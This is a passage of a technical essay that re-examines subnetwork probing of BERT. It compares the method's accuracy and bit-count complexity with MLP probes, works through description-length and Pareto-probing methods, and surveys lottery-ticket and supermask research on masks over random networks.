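| MLP-1 (Cao and colleagues) | 90.3 | 69.2 | 21.1 |
| Linear probe (Ray Choudhury and Kalra) | 94.4 | 63.5 | 30.9 |
| MLP probe (Ray Choudhury and Kalra) | 94.9 | 73.8 | 21.1 |

Compared with this stronger MLP, the subnetwork probe would do worse on trained BERT and better on the random model, the reverse of its result against MLP-1. The linear probe beats it on both, with a gap nine points wider.

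The two experiments differ in ways that can affect accuracy. Capital letters help a tagger recognize proper nouns, which gives cased BERT an advantage. Ray Choudhury and Kalra scored their probes on the test set, and their method of drawing random weights may also have differed. Still, two groups independently got about 94% from linear probes, so 90.25% is surprisingly low for an MLP. A hidden layer with 768 units is large enough to represent the few directions a tagger needs, so MLP-1 should at least come close to a linear probe.

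The learning rate may explain it. Cao and colleagues trained MLP-1 at 0.00005, the same rate they used for fine-tuning. A rate that low suits pretrained weights, but MLP-1's weights start out random. Both of the other groups used 0.001, 20 times higher, and Ray Choudhury and Kalra needed three epochs rather than 30 to reach their scores.

The subnetwork probe's head also used the low learning rate, but its mask scores trained at 0.2, which gave that probe another, faster way to reduce its loss. Masks need such a high rate, so if the comparison was unfair, it was because MLP-1 used a rate that suited fine-tuning. Cao and colleagues report no search over learning rates for either probe.

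MLP-1's score looks much more plausible on named entities than on tagging. Its F1 of 84.80 is about four points above the 80.64 that Liu and colleagues got from a linear probe on the last layer of cased BERT. They found a similar improvement on ELMo, where replacing the linear probe with an MLP raised F1 from 82.85 to 87.19. Whatever lowered MLP-1's tagging score seems to have had less effect here, which makes the subnetwork probe's lead of 3.14 points more credible.

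#### The last layer

MLP-1 also could use only BERT's last layer, whereas a mask can use the earlier ones too. Liu and colleagues scored each layer separately, which gives a rough idea of how much the earlier layers help. They split parsing into two easier tasks. In one, the probe gets two words, linked by a dependency in half the cases, and decides whether they are linked. In the other, it gets two linked words and names their relation.

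| BERT layer | Tagging | Detecting a link | Naming the relation | Named entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (embeddings) | 86.77 | 80.36 | 79.15 | 53.50 |
| 2 | 93.72 | 82.66 | 88.51 | 71.08 |
| 4 | 94.58 | 84.07 | 91.02 | 77.28 |
| Best (8 or 9) | 95.21 | 86.49 | 93.39 | 82.71 |
| 12 (last) | 93.86 | 83.99 | 91.70 | 80.64 |

Using the last layer instead of the best one lowers scores by 1.4 to 2.5 points. On named entities the drop is 2.1 points, about two thirds of the subnetwork probe's lead over MLP-1. An MLP might lose less than a linear probe, since it can recover information in more complicated forms. But in a fair comparison, MLP-1 would at least use its best layer or a mix of all layers.

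The same pattern appears in other models. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) examined a Dutch and a multilingual BERT and found that adjectives and adverbs become harder to tell apart in the later layers. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025), probes for syntax typically did best on middle layers. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) used the same English treebank and found that all 13 of its probes improved toward the middle of the network, then declined moderately near the output.

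#### The ten points on parsing

On trained BERT, the subnetwork probe has its largest lead in parsing, which is also the hardest result to check against other work. A labeled attachment score requires the probe to pick the right word from the whole sentence and name the relation, so it is not on the same scale as the pairwise scores above. A two-point loss on the pairwise tasks could correspond to a larger loss on full parsing.

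MLP-1 looks weak. It scored 76.65 on trained BERT, below the 79.10 that fine-tuning reached when starting from twelve random layers. A low learning rate and the restriction to the last layer may both have contributed.

Another possible reason is that a mask, unlike MLP-1, can change how words exchange information. Liu and colleagues tested whether a similar ability helps probes on ELMo. They compared an MLP with a small LSTM plus a linear layer, which had nearly the same number of parameters but could combine information across the sentence. The two performed about equally well on named entities. In predicting the label of the phrase three levels above a word in the parse tree, the MLP scored 78.80 and the LSTM 84.96.

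Cao and colleagues' results show a similar pattern, with the mask leading the MLP by three points on named entities and ten on parsing. Liu and colleagues took the LSTM's advantage as a sign that ELMo had not captured the information and that the probe had learned to gather it. Interpreting the mask's lead in the same way would count against the mask as a probe, since some of the ten points would come from its combining information in new ways. The scores alone don't show whether the mask did this or uncovered a parse BERT had already computed.

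#### One run per cell

Cao and colleagues give one score per cell and do not report how much scores vary across training runs or random resets. Because each reset is random, two reset encoders could give somewhat different scores even with identical probes.

Ray Choudhury and Kalra trained each probe three times and found that scores stayed within 0.1% of the average. If MLP-1's scores were equally stable, the differences of one to three points between it and the subnetwork probe on tagging are probably too large to come from variation between training runs. But training masks also involves random gates, so the subnetwork probe's scores may vary more. *Does My Representation Capture X?* (2021), which introduced a software tool for probing, used 50 runs of linear tagging probes to compare BERT's layers.

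Cao and colleagues could have done more runs. They used a single graphics card, and fine-tuning took about half an hour per task. If the probes took no longer, repeating all 27 runs in the main table would have taken less than 14 hours.

Nobody appears to have published the same comparison on a newer model. Later work has mostly used the mask without repeating the comparison. Conmy and colleagues, for example, did not train a classification head, used a different loss, and replaced activations with those from altered inputs instead of setting weights to zero. Kumon and Yanaka kept the original mask but used it to study how small transformers generalize. The 2021 table is still the main evidence for the claim about MLP probes.

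### When training is the limit

Fine-tuning the reset encoder for tagging gave 86.47%, lower than either probe's score on the same model. This is odd because fine-tuning can set any weight to zero, so in principle it could have found any network that the subnetwork probe could, including the one that scored 87.53%.

Gradient descent may have failed to find a good solution from random layers at such a low learning rate, or it may have fitted the training sentences well but done worse on new ones. Either way, the score depends on how the training went as well as on what the network can represent. The same must be true of some of the probe scores, so a probe could score low on a random model because training failed to make use of its capacity.

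The four scores available for tagging without trained layers are strikingly close together:

| Method | Input | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Subnetwork probe | Reset encoder | 87.53 |
| Linear probe (Liu and colleagues) | BERT's embeddings | 86.77 |
| MLP-1 | Reset encoder | 86.53 |
| Fine-tuning | Reset encoder | 86.47 |

The linear probe used no transformer layers and received one embedding at a time, so it could use a word's identity and position but not its neighbors. The other three scored within a point of it, which suggests that they too relied mostly on word identity. Cao and colleagues anticipated this in a footnote, writing that the reset encoder should do better on tasks that depend mainly on word type, such as tagging.

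This makes the reset encoder a weak test on tagging. A probe that memorizes a tag for each common word will get close to 87%, which leaves only a few points for probes to differ by. Memorized words can contribute much of a probe's accuracy on a random network. In Ray Choudhury and Kalra's experiment, removing them from the test set lowered the MLP's tagging accuracy from about 74% to 31% on random BERT, and from about 95% to 80% on trained BERT. The gap between trained and random BERT grew from 21 points to 48 with no change to the probe.

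The embeddings alone are much less useful for parsing, and fine-tuning the reset encoder reached 79.10, about 25 points above both probes. Training could therefore build something useful out of the random layers, but neither probe did. This result is more informative than the tagging scores, but it does not distinguish the two probes, which scored 0.22 points apart.

### Which layers did the masks keep?

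Unlike an MLP probe, a mask also identifies the weights that the task seems to need. Cao and colleagues measured the share of weights the masks kept in each BERT layer. In trained BERT, the weights kept for tagging were concentrated in the lowest layers, those for parsing higher up, and those for named entities higher still. In the reset encoder, the masks kept weights evenly across the layers.

Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, had already found the same order (tagging, then parsing, then named entities) by training classifiers on BERT's layers. Cao and colleagues argue that their masks strengthen this result because pruning locates a task directly. Agreement between two quite different methods is some evidence for the order, but three tasks have only six possible orders, so a method that placed them at random would match one time in six. Cao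 and colleagues also don't report whether the order holds across repeated runs.

The layer scores from Liu and colleagues offer a partial check. By layer 2, their tagging probe had made 82% of its total improvement from the embeddings to the best layer, compared with 60% for named entities, so tagging does seem to come earlier. The order of named entities and dependencies is less clear. By the same layer, the probe for naming a dependency relation had made 66% of its improvement, slightly ahead of named entities, but the probe for detecting a link had made only 38%.

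The masks on this map differ from those in the main table. To remove as many weights as possible, Cao and colleagues chose the highest penalty that kept a probe within 10% of fine-tuning. Their appendix scores imply a penalty of 25 for tagging and parsing and 5 for named entities. The named entity mask was therefore penalized less for keeping weights, so the total number it kept is hard to compare with the others. It is safer to compare how the kept weights are distributed across layers.

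For the reset encoder, the same rule would leave parsing and named entities without a penalty, because the best masks scored 54.93 on parsing and 68.09 on named entities, well over 10% below fine-tuning's 79.10 and 81.80. Cao and colleagues don't explain what they did instead, though they may have reused the penalties from trained BERT.

We would expect an even spread across random layers, since none of them is especially useful. A study of a French speech model, *What has LeBenchmark Learnt about French Syntax?* (2024), found a similar pattern with ordinary probes. Tagging accuracy on a randomly initialized copy of the model stayed at about 24% across all layers. On the trained model, it rose from 36.8% at the first layer to 65.5% at layer 15, then dropped sharply in the last three layers.

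The contrast between the two maps is good evidence that a mask responds to what BERT learned in training, which is part of what Cao and colleagues mean by a faithful probe. It provides little evidence about capacity, because a mask that had memorized thousands of words would be no more likely to favor one random layer over another than a mask that had learned nothing.

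## How many bits does a mask hold, and does that make it the simpler probe?

Scores on random models are indirect evidence about a probe's capacity. Cao and colleagues also measure capacity more directly, by counting the bits needed to specify each probe. A probe specified by b bits can represent at most 2^b different functions, so a probe with few bits can fit few labelings. The idea comes from work on description length, where the counting was more careful.

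### Sending the labels

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) treats probing as a problem of sending a message. Alice and Bob both have the model's vector for every word in a corpus, but only Alice has the labels. She wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible.

Cao and colleagues' tagging data has 17 tags, according to Universal Dependencies' *UD English EWT*, so encoding each word's tag without a probe takes log₂ 17, or 4.09 bits. If Alice and Bob share a trained probe, it takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability that the probe gives to the correct tag. That is 0.15 bits when p is 0.9, 1 bit when it is 0.5 and 6.6 bits when it is 0.01. The total over the corpus equals the cross-entropy loss that probes normally minimize in training.

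Bob doesn't start with the probe, though, so Alice has to send that as well. The description length is the total number of bits she sends for the probe and the labels. If the probe has memorized thousands of tags, she can send the labels in few bits, but she needs many bits to send the probe because it has to store those tags.

Writing out every weight to a fixed precision would be very wasteful, so Voita and Titov use two better codes. The variational code replaces each weight with a probability distribution over its possible values. Its length is

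KL(β‖α) − E[Σ log₂ p(yᵢ|xᵢ)]

where α is a prior distribution that Alice and Bob agree on before training, β is the distribution after training, and E averages over weights drawn from β. KL measures how far β has moved from α. If a weight can take almost any value without hurting the predictions, its distribution can stay near the prior and the weight costs almost nothing. A weight that needs a precise value costs more.

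The online code sends the labels without sending the probe's weights. Alice and Bob agree on the probe's architecture, random seed and training procedure. Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels without a probe. They each train the same probe on those labels, and Alice uses it to send the next 0.1%. They keep retraining on all the labels sent so far, whose number roughly doubles each time, until Bob has them all. A probe that learns the task from a few examples gives a short code. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites earlier work in which variational codes were often loose and online codes much tighter, but in Voita and Titov's experiments the two mostly agreed.

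They tested an MLP with two hidden layers of 1,000 units on ELMo, using about 950,000 training words with 45 tags and Hewitt and Liang's control task. Each cell gives the result for real tags, then for control tags. Code lengths are in thousands of bits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy | Variational code | Online code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (embeddings) | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
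| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

On the embeddings, the probe is more accurate on the random control tags than on the real ones, but the code for the control tags is at least 1.6 times as long. Code length also distinguishes trained models from random ones. In a second experiment, Voita and Titov kept ELMo's embeddings and replaced the layers above them with random matrices, much like the reset encoder. Tagging accuracy on the first layer fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%, while the online code grew from 192,000 bits to 294,000.

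These description lengths depend on the probe, the model and the labels together, so they don't measure the probe's capacity alone. On layer 1, the same MLP has an online code of 96,000 bits for one set of labels and 515,000 for another, although it could fit the same number of labelings in both cases.

### Plotting accuracy against complexity

Cao and colleagues took their way of presenting the comparison from *Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020). Pimentel and colleagues train many probes, from simple to complex, rather than choosing one, and plot each probe's accuracy against its complexity. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. The optimal probes form a frontier, and one set of vectors dominates another if its frontier is higher at every level of complexity. They summarize the frontier with one number, the area under it, which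 they call the Pareto hypervolume.

They argue that simplicity alone is as bad a guide as accuracy alone. Among linear probes with a small nuclear norm (a measure of the size of the weight matrix), the best vectors for tagging were one-hot encodings, which contain only the word's identity. In Basque, Finnish and Turkish, one-hot encodings and fastText, a set of fixed word vectors, dominated BERT on tagging at every level of complexity. This is plausible because looking up each word in a dictionary built from the training data tags 86% of English words correctly. Full dependency parsing gave a more sensible ranking, with a hypervolume on English of 0.57 for BERT, 0.40 for fastText and 0.39 for random word vectors.

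The one-hot result also shows that how simple a probe looks depends heavily on the measure of complexity. A linear probe on one-hot vectors can store a separate score for every pairing of a word with a tag, making it in effect a dictionary with hundreds of thousands of entries. But with 17 tags its matrix can't have a rank above 17, so it would count as simple if complexity were measured by rank. Pimentel and colleagues point out that description length has the same weakness, because a researcher can always "hack" the prior to give a favored probe a short description.

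For this reason they also measure complexity without counting parameters. They shuffle the labels among the words of the training set, train the probe on the shuffled labels, and record its accuracy on the same set. Since the shuffled labels follow no rule, the probe can only memorize them. A word such as "office" can have a different tag each time it occurs, unlike in Hewitt and Liang's control task.

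Pimentel and colleagues also separate a probe's capacity, which is what its weights could represent, from its bias, which is what training tends to find. Limiting the rank of a matrix reduces capacity, while penalizing its nuclear norm leaves capacity unchanged and steers training toward matrices with a smaller norm. In a subnetwork probe, the size of each gate's block sets the capacity, and the penalty λ affects the bias.

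### The uniform code

Cao and colleagues use a much simpler code than Voita and Titov, one that uses the same number of bits for every parameter of a given type. A mask entry is 0 or 1, so it takes one bit. An MLP weight that lies between a and b and needs precision ε takes log₂((b − a)/ε) bits. For example, a weight between −1 and 1 with a precision of 1/128 can have 256 values, so it needs 8 bits. To avoid picking a precision, they plot MLP-1 twice, at 1 bit and at 32 bits per weight.

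For the mask, the count depends on the size of the blocks. Taking BERT as 72 matrices of 768 by 768, as Cao and colleagues do, the nine sizes they tried give:

| Weights under one gate (rows × columns) | Bits in the mask |
|---|---|
| 768 × 768 (whole matrix) | 72 |
| 768 × 192 | 288 |
| 768 × 24 | 2,304 |
| 768 × 6 | 9,216 |
| 768 × 1 (neuron-level) | 55,296 |
| 192 × 1 | 221,184 |
| 24 × 1 | 1,769,472 |
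| 6 × 1 | 7,077,888 |
| 1 × 1 (weight-level) | 42,467,328 |

The two matrices of MLP-1 together have 1,536 weights for each unit of rank. Five of the nine ranks in the paper are enough to show the range:

| Rank of MLP-1 | At 1 bit per weight | At 32 bits per weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,536 | 49,152 |
| 10 | 15,360 | 491,520 |
| 50 | 76,800 | 2,457,600 |
| 250 | 384,000 | 12,288,000 |
| 768 | 1,179,648 | 37,748,736 |

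The neuron-level mask has 21 times fewer bits than the full-rank MLP-1 if we count each MLP weight as 1 bit, and 683 times fewer if we count each as 32. The main accuracy results use this mask, so the uniform code supports the claim of lower capacity for those results. The weight-level mask has 36 times more bits than the full-rank MLP-1 at 1 bit per MLP weight, and it still has more at 32. Subnetwork probes as a class are therefore not simpler than MLPs by the paper's own measure.

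Both counts need small corrections. At full rank, Alice could send the product of MLP-1's two matrices instead of both matrices, which would halve the count to 589,824. Going by the layer sizes in *MosaicBERT* (2023), the mask counts are too low because 24 of the 72 matrices are four times as large as Cao and colleagues assume. A weight-level mask over all 72 has 84.9 million bits. A neuron-level mask has 82,944 if each column gets one gate, or 110,592 if each gate covers 768 weights. The corrected neuron-level count is still well below the count for the full-rank MLP-1, and the weight-level count is still above it.

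#### Shorter codes for sparse masks

One bit per entry is the best possible code only if every mask is equally likely. If Bob knows that a mask with n entries keeps exactly k of them, Alice needs only log₂ C(n, k) bits to tell him which mask it is, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k entries from n. A neuron-level mask that keeps 5,530 of its 55,296 columns, or one in ten, takes about 25,900 bits instead of 55,296. Sending k takes another 16 bits if Bob doesn't already know it.

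The same trick can bring a weight-level mask below an MLP in bits, but only if the mask is very sparse. A mask that keeps 1% of 42.5 million weights takes about 3.4 million bits, nearly three times as many as the full-rank MLP-1 at 1 bit per weight. It would have to keep less than about 0.28% of the weights to take fewer bits than that MLP. If the MLP uses 32 bits per weight, keeping less than about 31% would be enough. The masks Kumon and Yanaka trained typically keep 60% of their weights, and a mask that dense takes only about 3% fewer bits than it would under the uniform code.

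This shorter code describes the mask that training found, but training could have produced any other mask. A sparse mask on real tags therefore doesn't show that the mask would also have been sparse on random tags. Showing that would require fixing the number of kept weights in advance.

### Does the mask win at every budget?

Cao and colleagues plot accuracy on trained BERT against the logarithm of the number of bits. They report that the subnetwork probe Pareto-dominates MLP-1 (it is more accurate at any complexity), even if each MLP weight counts as only 1 bit. On tagging and parsing, the subnetwork probe does well with 72 bits, while MLP-1's accuracy drops steeply at around 20,000 bits, which corresponds to a rank of about 13 at 1 bit per weight.

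The 72-bit result is less remarkable than it sounds, because the mask accounts for little of the accuracy. A 72-bit mask can keep all 72 matrices, which leaves an ordinary linear probe, and two other groups tagged about 94% of words correctly with probes like that.

A head with no mask therefore belongs at zero bits, the left end of the curve. Cao and colleagues list nine mask sizes, starting at 72 bits, and don't describe a run without a mask. Their logarithmic axis couldn't have shown zero anyway. Without that result, a reader can't tell how much of the accuracy at 72 bits, or at 55,296, comes from the mask.

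MLP-1 has no equivalent starting point. As its rank shrinks, less of BERT's vector reaches the head, and at rank 1 the probe can predict at most two tags. Universal Dependencies' *Treebank Statistics* lists nouns, the most common category, as 17% of words, so two tags can cover at most about a third. A rank-1 MLP-1 takes 1,536 bits or more and does far worse than using no MLP. The low-bit half of the comparison was therefore bound to favor the mask, whichever probe was better at finding what BERT encodes.

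Giving the head x + MLP-1(x) instead of MLP-1(x) would fix this problem, because removing the MLP would then leave BERT's vector intact, just as an all-ones mask leaves BERT intact. Both curves would start from the same linear probe at zero bits, and their slopes would show how much each probe gains from additional bits.

At high budgets, MLP-1 can use the whole vector, so the rank limit can't explain its lower accuracy there. But those results have the same weaknesses as the main accuracy table.

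#### The head

Neither probe's bit count includes the classification head. For 17 tags, a linear head on BERT has 768 × 17 weights and 17 biases, or 13,073 trained parameters. At 32 bits each, that is 418,336 bits, more than seven times the size of the neuron-level mask.

Both probes have the same head, so including it moves both curves to the right by the same number of bits and can't change which is higher. But it makes the mask's advantage in simplicity look much smaller. Without the head, the smallest mask has 72 bits and the smallest MLP-1 has 1,536, about 21 times as many. With the head included at 1 bit per weight, the totals are 13,145 and 14,609, a difference of 11%.

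For parsing, the head is even larger. If the biaffine head works directly on 768-number vectors, the matrix it uses to score links has 589,824 weights, as many as the full-rank MLP-1 needs, and it needs more weights to name the relations. Calling the parsing probe a 72-bit probe leaves out nearly all of its trained parameters.

#### Is 1 bit per weight a lower bound?

Cao and colleagues call 1 bit per weight an overly optimistic figure for the MLP, but Voita and Titov's results suggest that it is too high. Their MLP on ELMo started with about 2.07 million weights, and its variational code for real tags on layer 1 was 85,000 bits, or less than 0.05 bits per weight, even including the bits needed to encode the labels.

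The code was so short because most of the MLP was unnecessary. The method of Louizos, Ullrich and Welling removes units during training. It shrank the two hidden layers from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35, leaving about 40,000 weights. On the control tags, the hidden layers kept 272 and 260 units.

An MLP with its own output layer, together with everything needed to recover 950,000 labels, took 85,000 bits. A neuron-level mask takes 55,296 bits, not counting an output layer or labels. The 85,000-bit figure comes from a different model and corpus, so it doesn't measure MLP-1. But it does mean that subnetwork probing's claim to dominate at every budget depends on a code that is quite inefficient for MLPs, although a better code would also benefit sparse masks.

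The online code would make a fairer comparison. As Pimentel and colleagues note, it depends only on the probabilities a probe produces, so it works for any two kinds of probe and includes the head. It also takes fairly little compute, since the ten probes in Voita and Titov's schedule train on portions of the data that add up to about one full training set. Cao and colleagues cite Voita and Titov as the source of their complexity measure, but chose the uniform code for simplicity.

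Even with a perfect code, the bits would count only the choice, and the length of the code would depend on what Alice and Bob already share. Bob needs BERT's vectors to use MLP-1, but he needs all of BERT's weights to use the mask. If they also shared two finished part-of-speech taggers, a single bit would pick one, and the resulting "probe" might tag 97% of words correctly no matter what BERT encoded. It would have almost no capacity, since it could produce only two labelings, but it would still be useless as a probe. A small number of bits can rule out memorizing, but it can't show that the answer came from what BERT learned.

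### How many random tags could a mask memorize?

The bit count is most useful as a limit on memorization. If BERT and the head are fixed and the mask has b entries, there are 2^b possible masks, so the probe can produce at most 2^b different labelings of the training words. This holds whether BERT's weights are trained or random.

Suppose each occurrence of a word in the training set gets one of the 17 tags at random. There are 17ⁿ ways to tag n training words, so a probe needs at least n log₂ 17 bits to be able to fit any of them. The treebank has 254,820 words, and Voita and Titov's counts for what appears to be the same data put about 50,000 of them in the development and test sets. That leaves roughly 204,000 for training, which matches the 203,919 training examples they list for labeling dependencies. The probe therefore needs at least about 834,000 bits.

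A neuron-level mask has 7% of that. It can't fit all the random tags, but it might fit some, and the same reasoning limits how many. One fixed labeling matches a share a or more of the random tags, for any a above 1/17, with probability at most 2^(−nD(a)), where

D(a) = a log₂(17a) + (1 − a) log₂(17(1 − a)/16)

There are 2^b masks to choose from, so the probability that at least one does so is at most 2^(b − nD(a)). This is very small once nD(a) is clearly larger than b, so we can't expect the mask to exceed the share at which nD(a) = b. Guessing gets 1 in 17 right, or about 6%.

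| Weights under one gate | Bits in the mask | Most random tags the mask could fit |
|---|---|---|
| 768 × 768 | 72 | 6% |
| 768 × 6 | 9,216 | 13% |
| 768 × 1 (neuron-level) | 55,296 | 25% |
| 192 × 1 | 221,184 | 50% |
| 24 × 1 | 1,769,472 | No limit from this bound |
| 1 × 1 (weight-level) | 42,467,328 | No limit from this bound |

Using the true sizes of BERT's matrices raises the limit for the neuron-level mask to at most 35%. Including the trained head raises it further. Under the very generous assumption that all 32 bits of every weight in the head are useful for memorizing, the head and a 55,296-bit mask would together hold about 474,000 bits. That is still too few to memorize all the random tags, but it would raise the limit to about 76%.

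The full-rank MLP-1 has no such limit. Even after the correction for its redundant weights, 2 bits for each of the 589,824 would exceed the 834,000 bits needed. Unlike the accuracy scores, this difference in capacity between MLP-1 and the neuron-level probe doesn't depend on how well either one trained.

The bound is much weaker against the kind of memorizing that Hewitt and Liang tested, where each distinct word keeps the same random tag everywhere. According to Universal Dependencies, 15,722 distinct words make up 81% of the treebank's vocabulary, which implies about 19,400 in total. Storing a random tag for each one takes 79,000 bits. A mask with 55,296 bits can hold tags for 13,500 words, and the words left out could all be rare. Masks with 82,944 or 110,592 bits can hold tags for every word. Counting bits therefore can't rule out that a neuron-level mask works as a dictionary, and on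 real tags a dictionary alone gets 86%.

A mask may have enough bits for the tags and still be unable to store them, because many masks may produce the same labeling, and training may not find one that works. Pimentel and colleagues' test with shuffled labels would show how much each probe memorizes in practice. Cao and colleagues did not report running this test or a control task on either probe.

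The capacity argument therefore holds for gates that cover whole matrices, groups of columns, single columns or 192 weights within a column. It fails for gates that cover 24 weights or fewer, because the mask then has more bits than the random tags require. Kumon and Yanaka relied on Cao and colleagues' claim that a mask learns little of the task by itself, but they used weight-level masks, so they would need other evidence for that claim.

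## How much can a mask build out of random weights?

The number of bits in a mask sets an upper limit on how much it can memorize, but a real mask may memorize far less. On a random network, a mask can only delete weights that were not chosen for the task. Research on pruning has found that deletion alone can still produce accurate networks if the mask can remove individual weights and the random network is wide enough.

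### Making a weight by deleting others

Suppose a task needs a connection with a weight of 0.37, and a random network has six parallel connections with these weights:

0.82, −0.47, 0.15, −0.91, 0.64, −0.28

Parallel connections carry the same input to the same output, so their weights add up. The closest single weight, 0.15, is a poor match, but keeping 0.64 and −0.28 and deleting the rest gives 0.36. If the target were −0.60, keeping 0.15, −0.47 and −0.28 would match it exactly. This is the subset-sum problem, which involves choosing numbers from a list so that they add up to a target.

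Six numbers have 64 subsets, and each additional number doubles the count. As the list grows, the possible sums get closer together, so the error of the best subset falls roughly exponentially. A single random number between −1 and 1 has about a 1% chance of landing within 0.01 of a given target, so finding one takes a hundred draws or more. Twenty such numbers are usually more than enough to contain a subset whose sum is that close.

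A hidden layer provides the equivalent of parallel connections between two units, which neural networks otherwise lack. The path through hidden unit i multiplies the input x by uᵢvᵢ, where uᵢ is the weight into the unit and vᵢ is the weight from it to the output. A hundred hidden units provide a hundred paths, and the mask determines which are kept. ReLU units block negative values, so positive and negative inputs need separate groups of paths.

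Pensia, Nagle and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum*, used random numbers to rebuild a trained network that recognizes handwritten digits. For each of its 397,000 weights, they drew about 21 random numbers and used a solver to find a subset whose sum was close to that weight. The rebuilt network classified 97.19% of test images correctly, the same as the original. However, the solver needed 21.5 hours on 36 processor cores and was given every weight it had to approximate, whereas someone training a probe has only the labels.

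### Masks on untrained image networks

This line of work began with *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2018), in which Frankle and Carbin trained a network, deleted its smallest weights, reset the others to their original random values and trained again. In one digit-recognition network, a subnetwork with only 3.6% of the weights performed as well as the full network. They called such a subnetwork a winning ticket. Its weights still needed training, so the result is little evidence of what a mask can do alone.

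Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019), in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, applied the mask to the original random weights before the second round of training and got nearly 40% accuracy on handwritten digits, compared with 10% for guessing. Their explanation was that masking is itself a kind of training. The mask deletes the weights that end up small, which are often ones that training was moving toward zero. Setting them to zero completes that move, even though the remaining weights go back to their starting values.

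"Deconstructing Lottery Tickets" uses the term supermask for a mask that makes an untrained network more accurate than guessing, and it tests two ways to find better ones. The first keeps weights that are large after training and have the same sign as before. The second leaves the network untrained and learns the mask by gradient descent, using random gates much like those in a subnetwork probe, except that each gate is always fully open or fully closed. The table gives test accuracy for a digit network and three networks that classify small photographs into ten categories.

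| Network | Mask from the rule | Learned mask | Learned mask, rescaled weights | Trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 79.3 | 95.3 | 97.8 | 97.7 |
| Photographs, 2 convolutional layers | 22.3 | 64.4 | 65.0 | 69.2 |
| Photographs, 4 convolutional layers | 23.7 | 65.4 | 71.7 | 75.4 |
| Photographs, 6 convolutional layers | 24.0 | 65.3 | 76.3 | 78.3 |

Rescaling multiplies a layer's remaining weights by a single number to make up for the deleted ones. If the mask keeps half of a layer's weights, those weights double in size. With rescaling, learned masks came within about four percentage points of the accuracy of trained weights on every network. The masks' accuracies are slightly inflated because each is the best test accuracy over several levels of pruning. The masks also overfitted the training photographs on the two larger networks, so Zhou and colleagues had to stop training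 early. Masks over random weights can therefore memorize training examples as well as learn patterns that apply to new ones.

Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, moved to ImageNet, a much harder collection of photographs. They dropped the random gates because they suspected the gates made training unstable in large networks. Their method, edge-popup, gives each weight a score and keeps a fixed percentage of the weights in each layer, those with the highest scores. Gradient descent updates the scores of deleted weights too, so a deleted weight can return.

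| Network | Trained, all weights | Random weights from a normal distribution, 30% kept | Random signs with one magnitude per layer, 30% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 61.7 | 68.6 |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 78.1 | 68.0 | 73.3 |

The best subnetwork had 20.6 million weights and scored 73.3%, the same as a trained ResNet-34 with 21.8 million. None of the subnetwork's weights were trained, not even in the last layer, whereas a subnetwork probe has a trained head as well as a mask.

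They also found that accuracy was highest when masks kept between 30% and 70% of the weights, the range where the most masks are possible. Wider networks did better even when the number of kept weights stayed the same, so the improvement came from having more weights to choose from. The table also shows that changing only the distribution from which the random weights were drawn raised the ordinary ResNet-50's score by seven points.

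### How wide must the random network be?

A strong lottery ticket is a subnetwork of a random network that performs well without any training of its weights. *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Malach, Yehudai and colleagues, 2020) gave the first proof that these exist. If a random ReLU network is twice as deep as a target network and wide enough, it almost certainly contains a subnetwork that closely approximates the target, as long as the target's weights are not too large.

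For each target weight, the proof uses an existing path in the random network whose first weight is close to the target weight and whose second weight is close to 1, plus a matching path for negative inputs. It doesn't add up several paths to approximate the weight. If both weights have to be within 0.01 of these values, only about one path in 20,000 qualifies. The random network must therefore be very wide, although the mask keeps only about two paths for each target weight.

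Pensia and colleagues replaced the ready-made paths with subset sums. For a target with l layers of d units and a maximum error of ε, they compare the widths as follows, leaving out constants and minor factors:

Malach and colleagues: d⁵l²/ε²

Pensia and colleagues: d log(dl/ε)

Doubling the target's width multiplies the first figure by 32 and the second by slightly more than 2. Pensia and colleagues also proved that no method can do much better for two-layer networks. There must be at least as many masks as distinguishable targets, so the width must grow at least in proportion to d log(1/ε).

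In their version, a single random network contains a good approximation of every target network of the given size. These targets include networks that tag parts of speech and networks that have memorized the random labels of a control task. Where the theorem applies, a mask can therefore score high without relying on anything the weights learned in training.

These proofs show that a good mask exists, but a probe also has to find it. Malach and colleagues showed that no efficient algorithm can always find the best weight-level mask, under standard assumptions about which problems are hard. Such an algorithm could also find the best two-layer network for any data, which is known to be intractable in the worst case. Ordinary training faces the same theoretical obstacle and usually works anyway. The image experiments suggest the same is true of masks, since gradient descent found good ones without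 knowing any target weights.

### Random transformers

The image networks had no attention layers, so those results don't show whether masks work as well on models like BERT. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, tested masks on machine translation. Their transformer's six encoder and six decoder layers all reused one layer's random weights, but each had its own weight-level mask. This worked about as well as giving every layer its own random weights.

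The table shows BLEU scores, which measure how closely a translation matches human reference translations on a scale from 0 to 100. The masks kept half of the weights.

| Model | German to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| Masked random layer, random embeddings | 29.45 | 17.29 |
| Masked random layer, pretrained embeddings | 30.95 | 20.35 |
| The same at twice the width | 34.14 | 25.24 |
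| Trained transformer of normal width | 34.66 | 27.51 |

With all weights random, the masked model reached 85% of the trained model's score on German-to-English translation and 63% on English-to-German. Pretrained embeddings added 1.5 and 3.1 points, respectively. These embeddings came from trained translation models, so they probably helped more than embeddings trained for another purpose would have. Doubling the width added more, 3.2 and 4.9 points, but the wider models also used embeddings from wider trained models.

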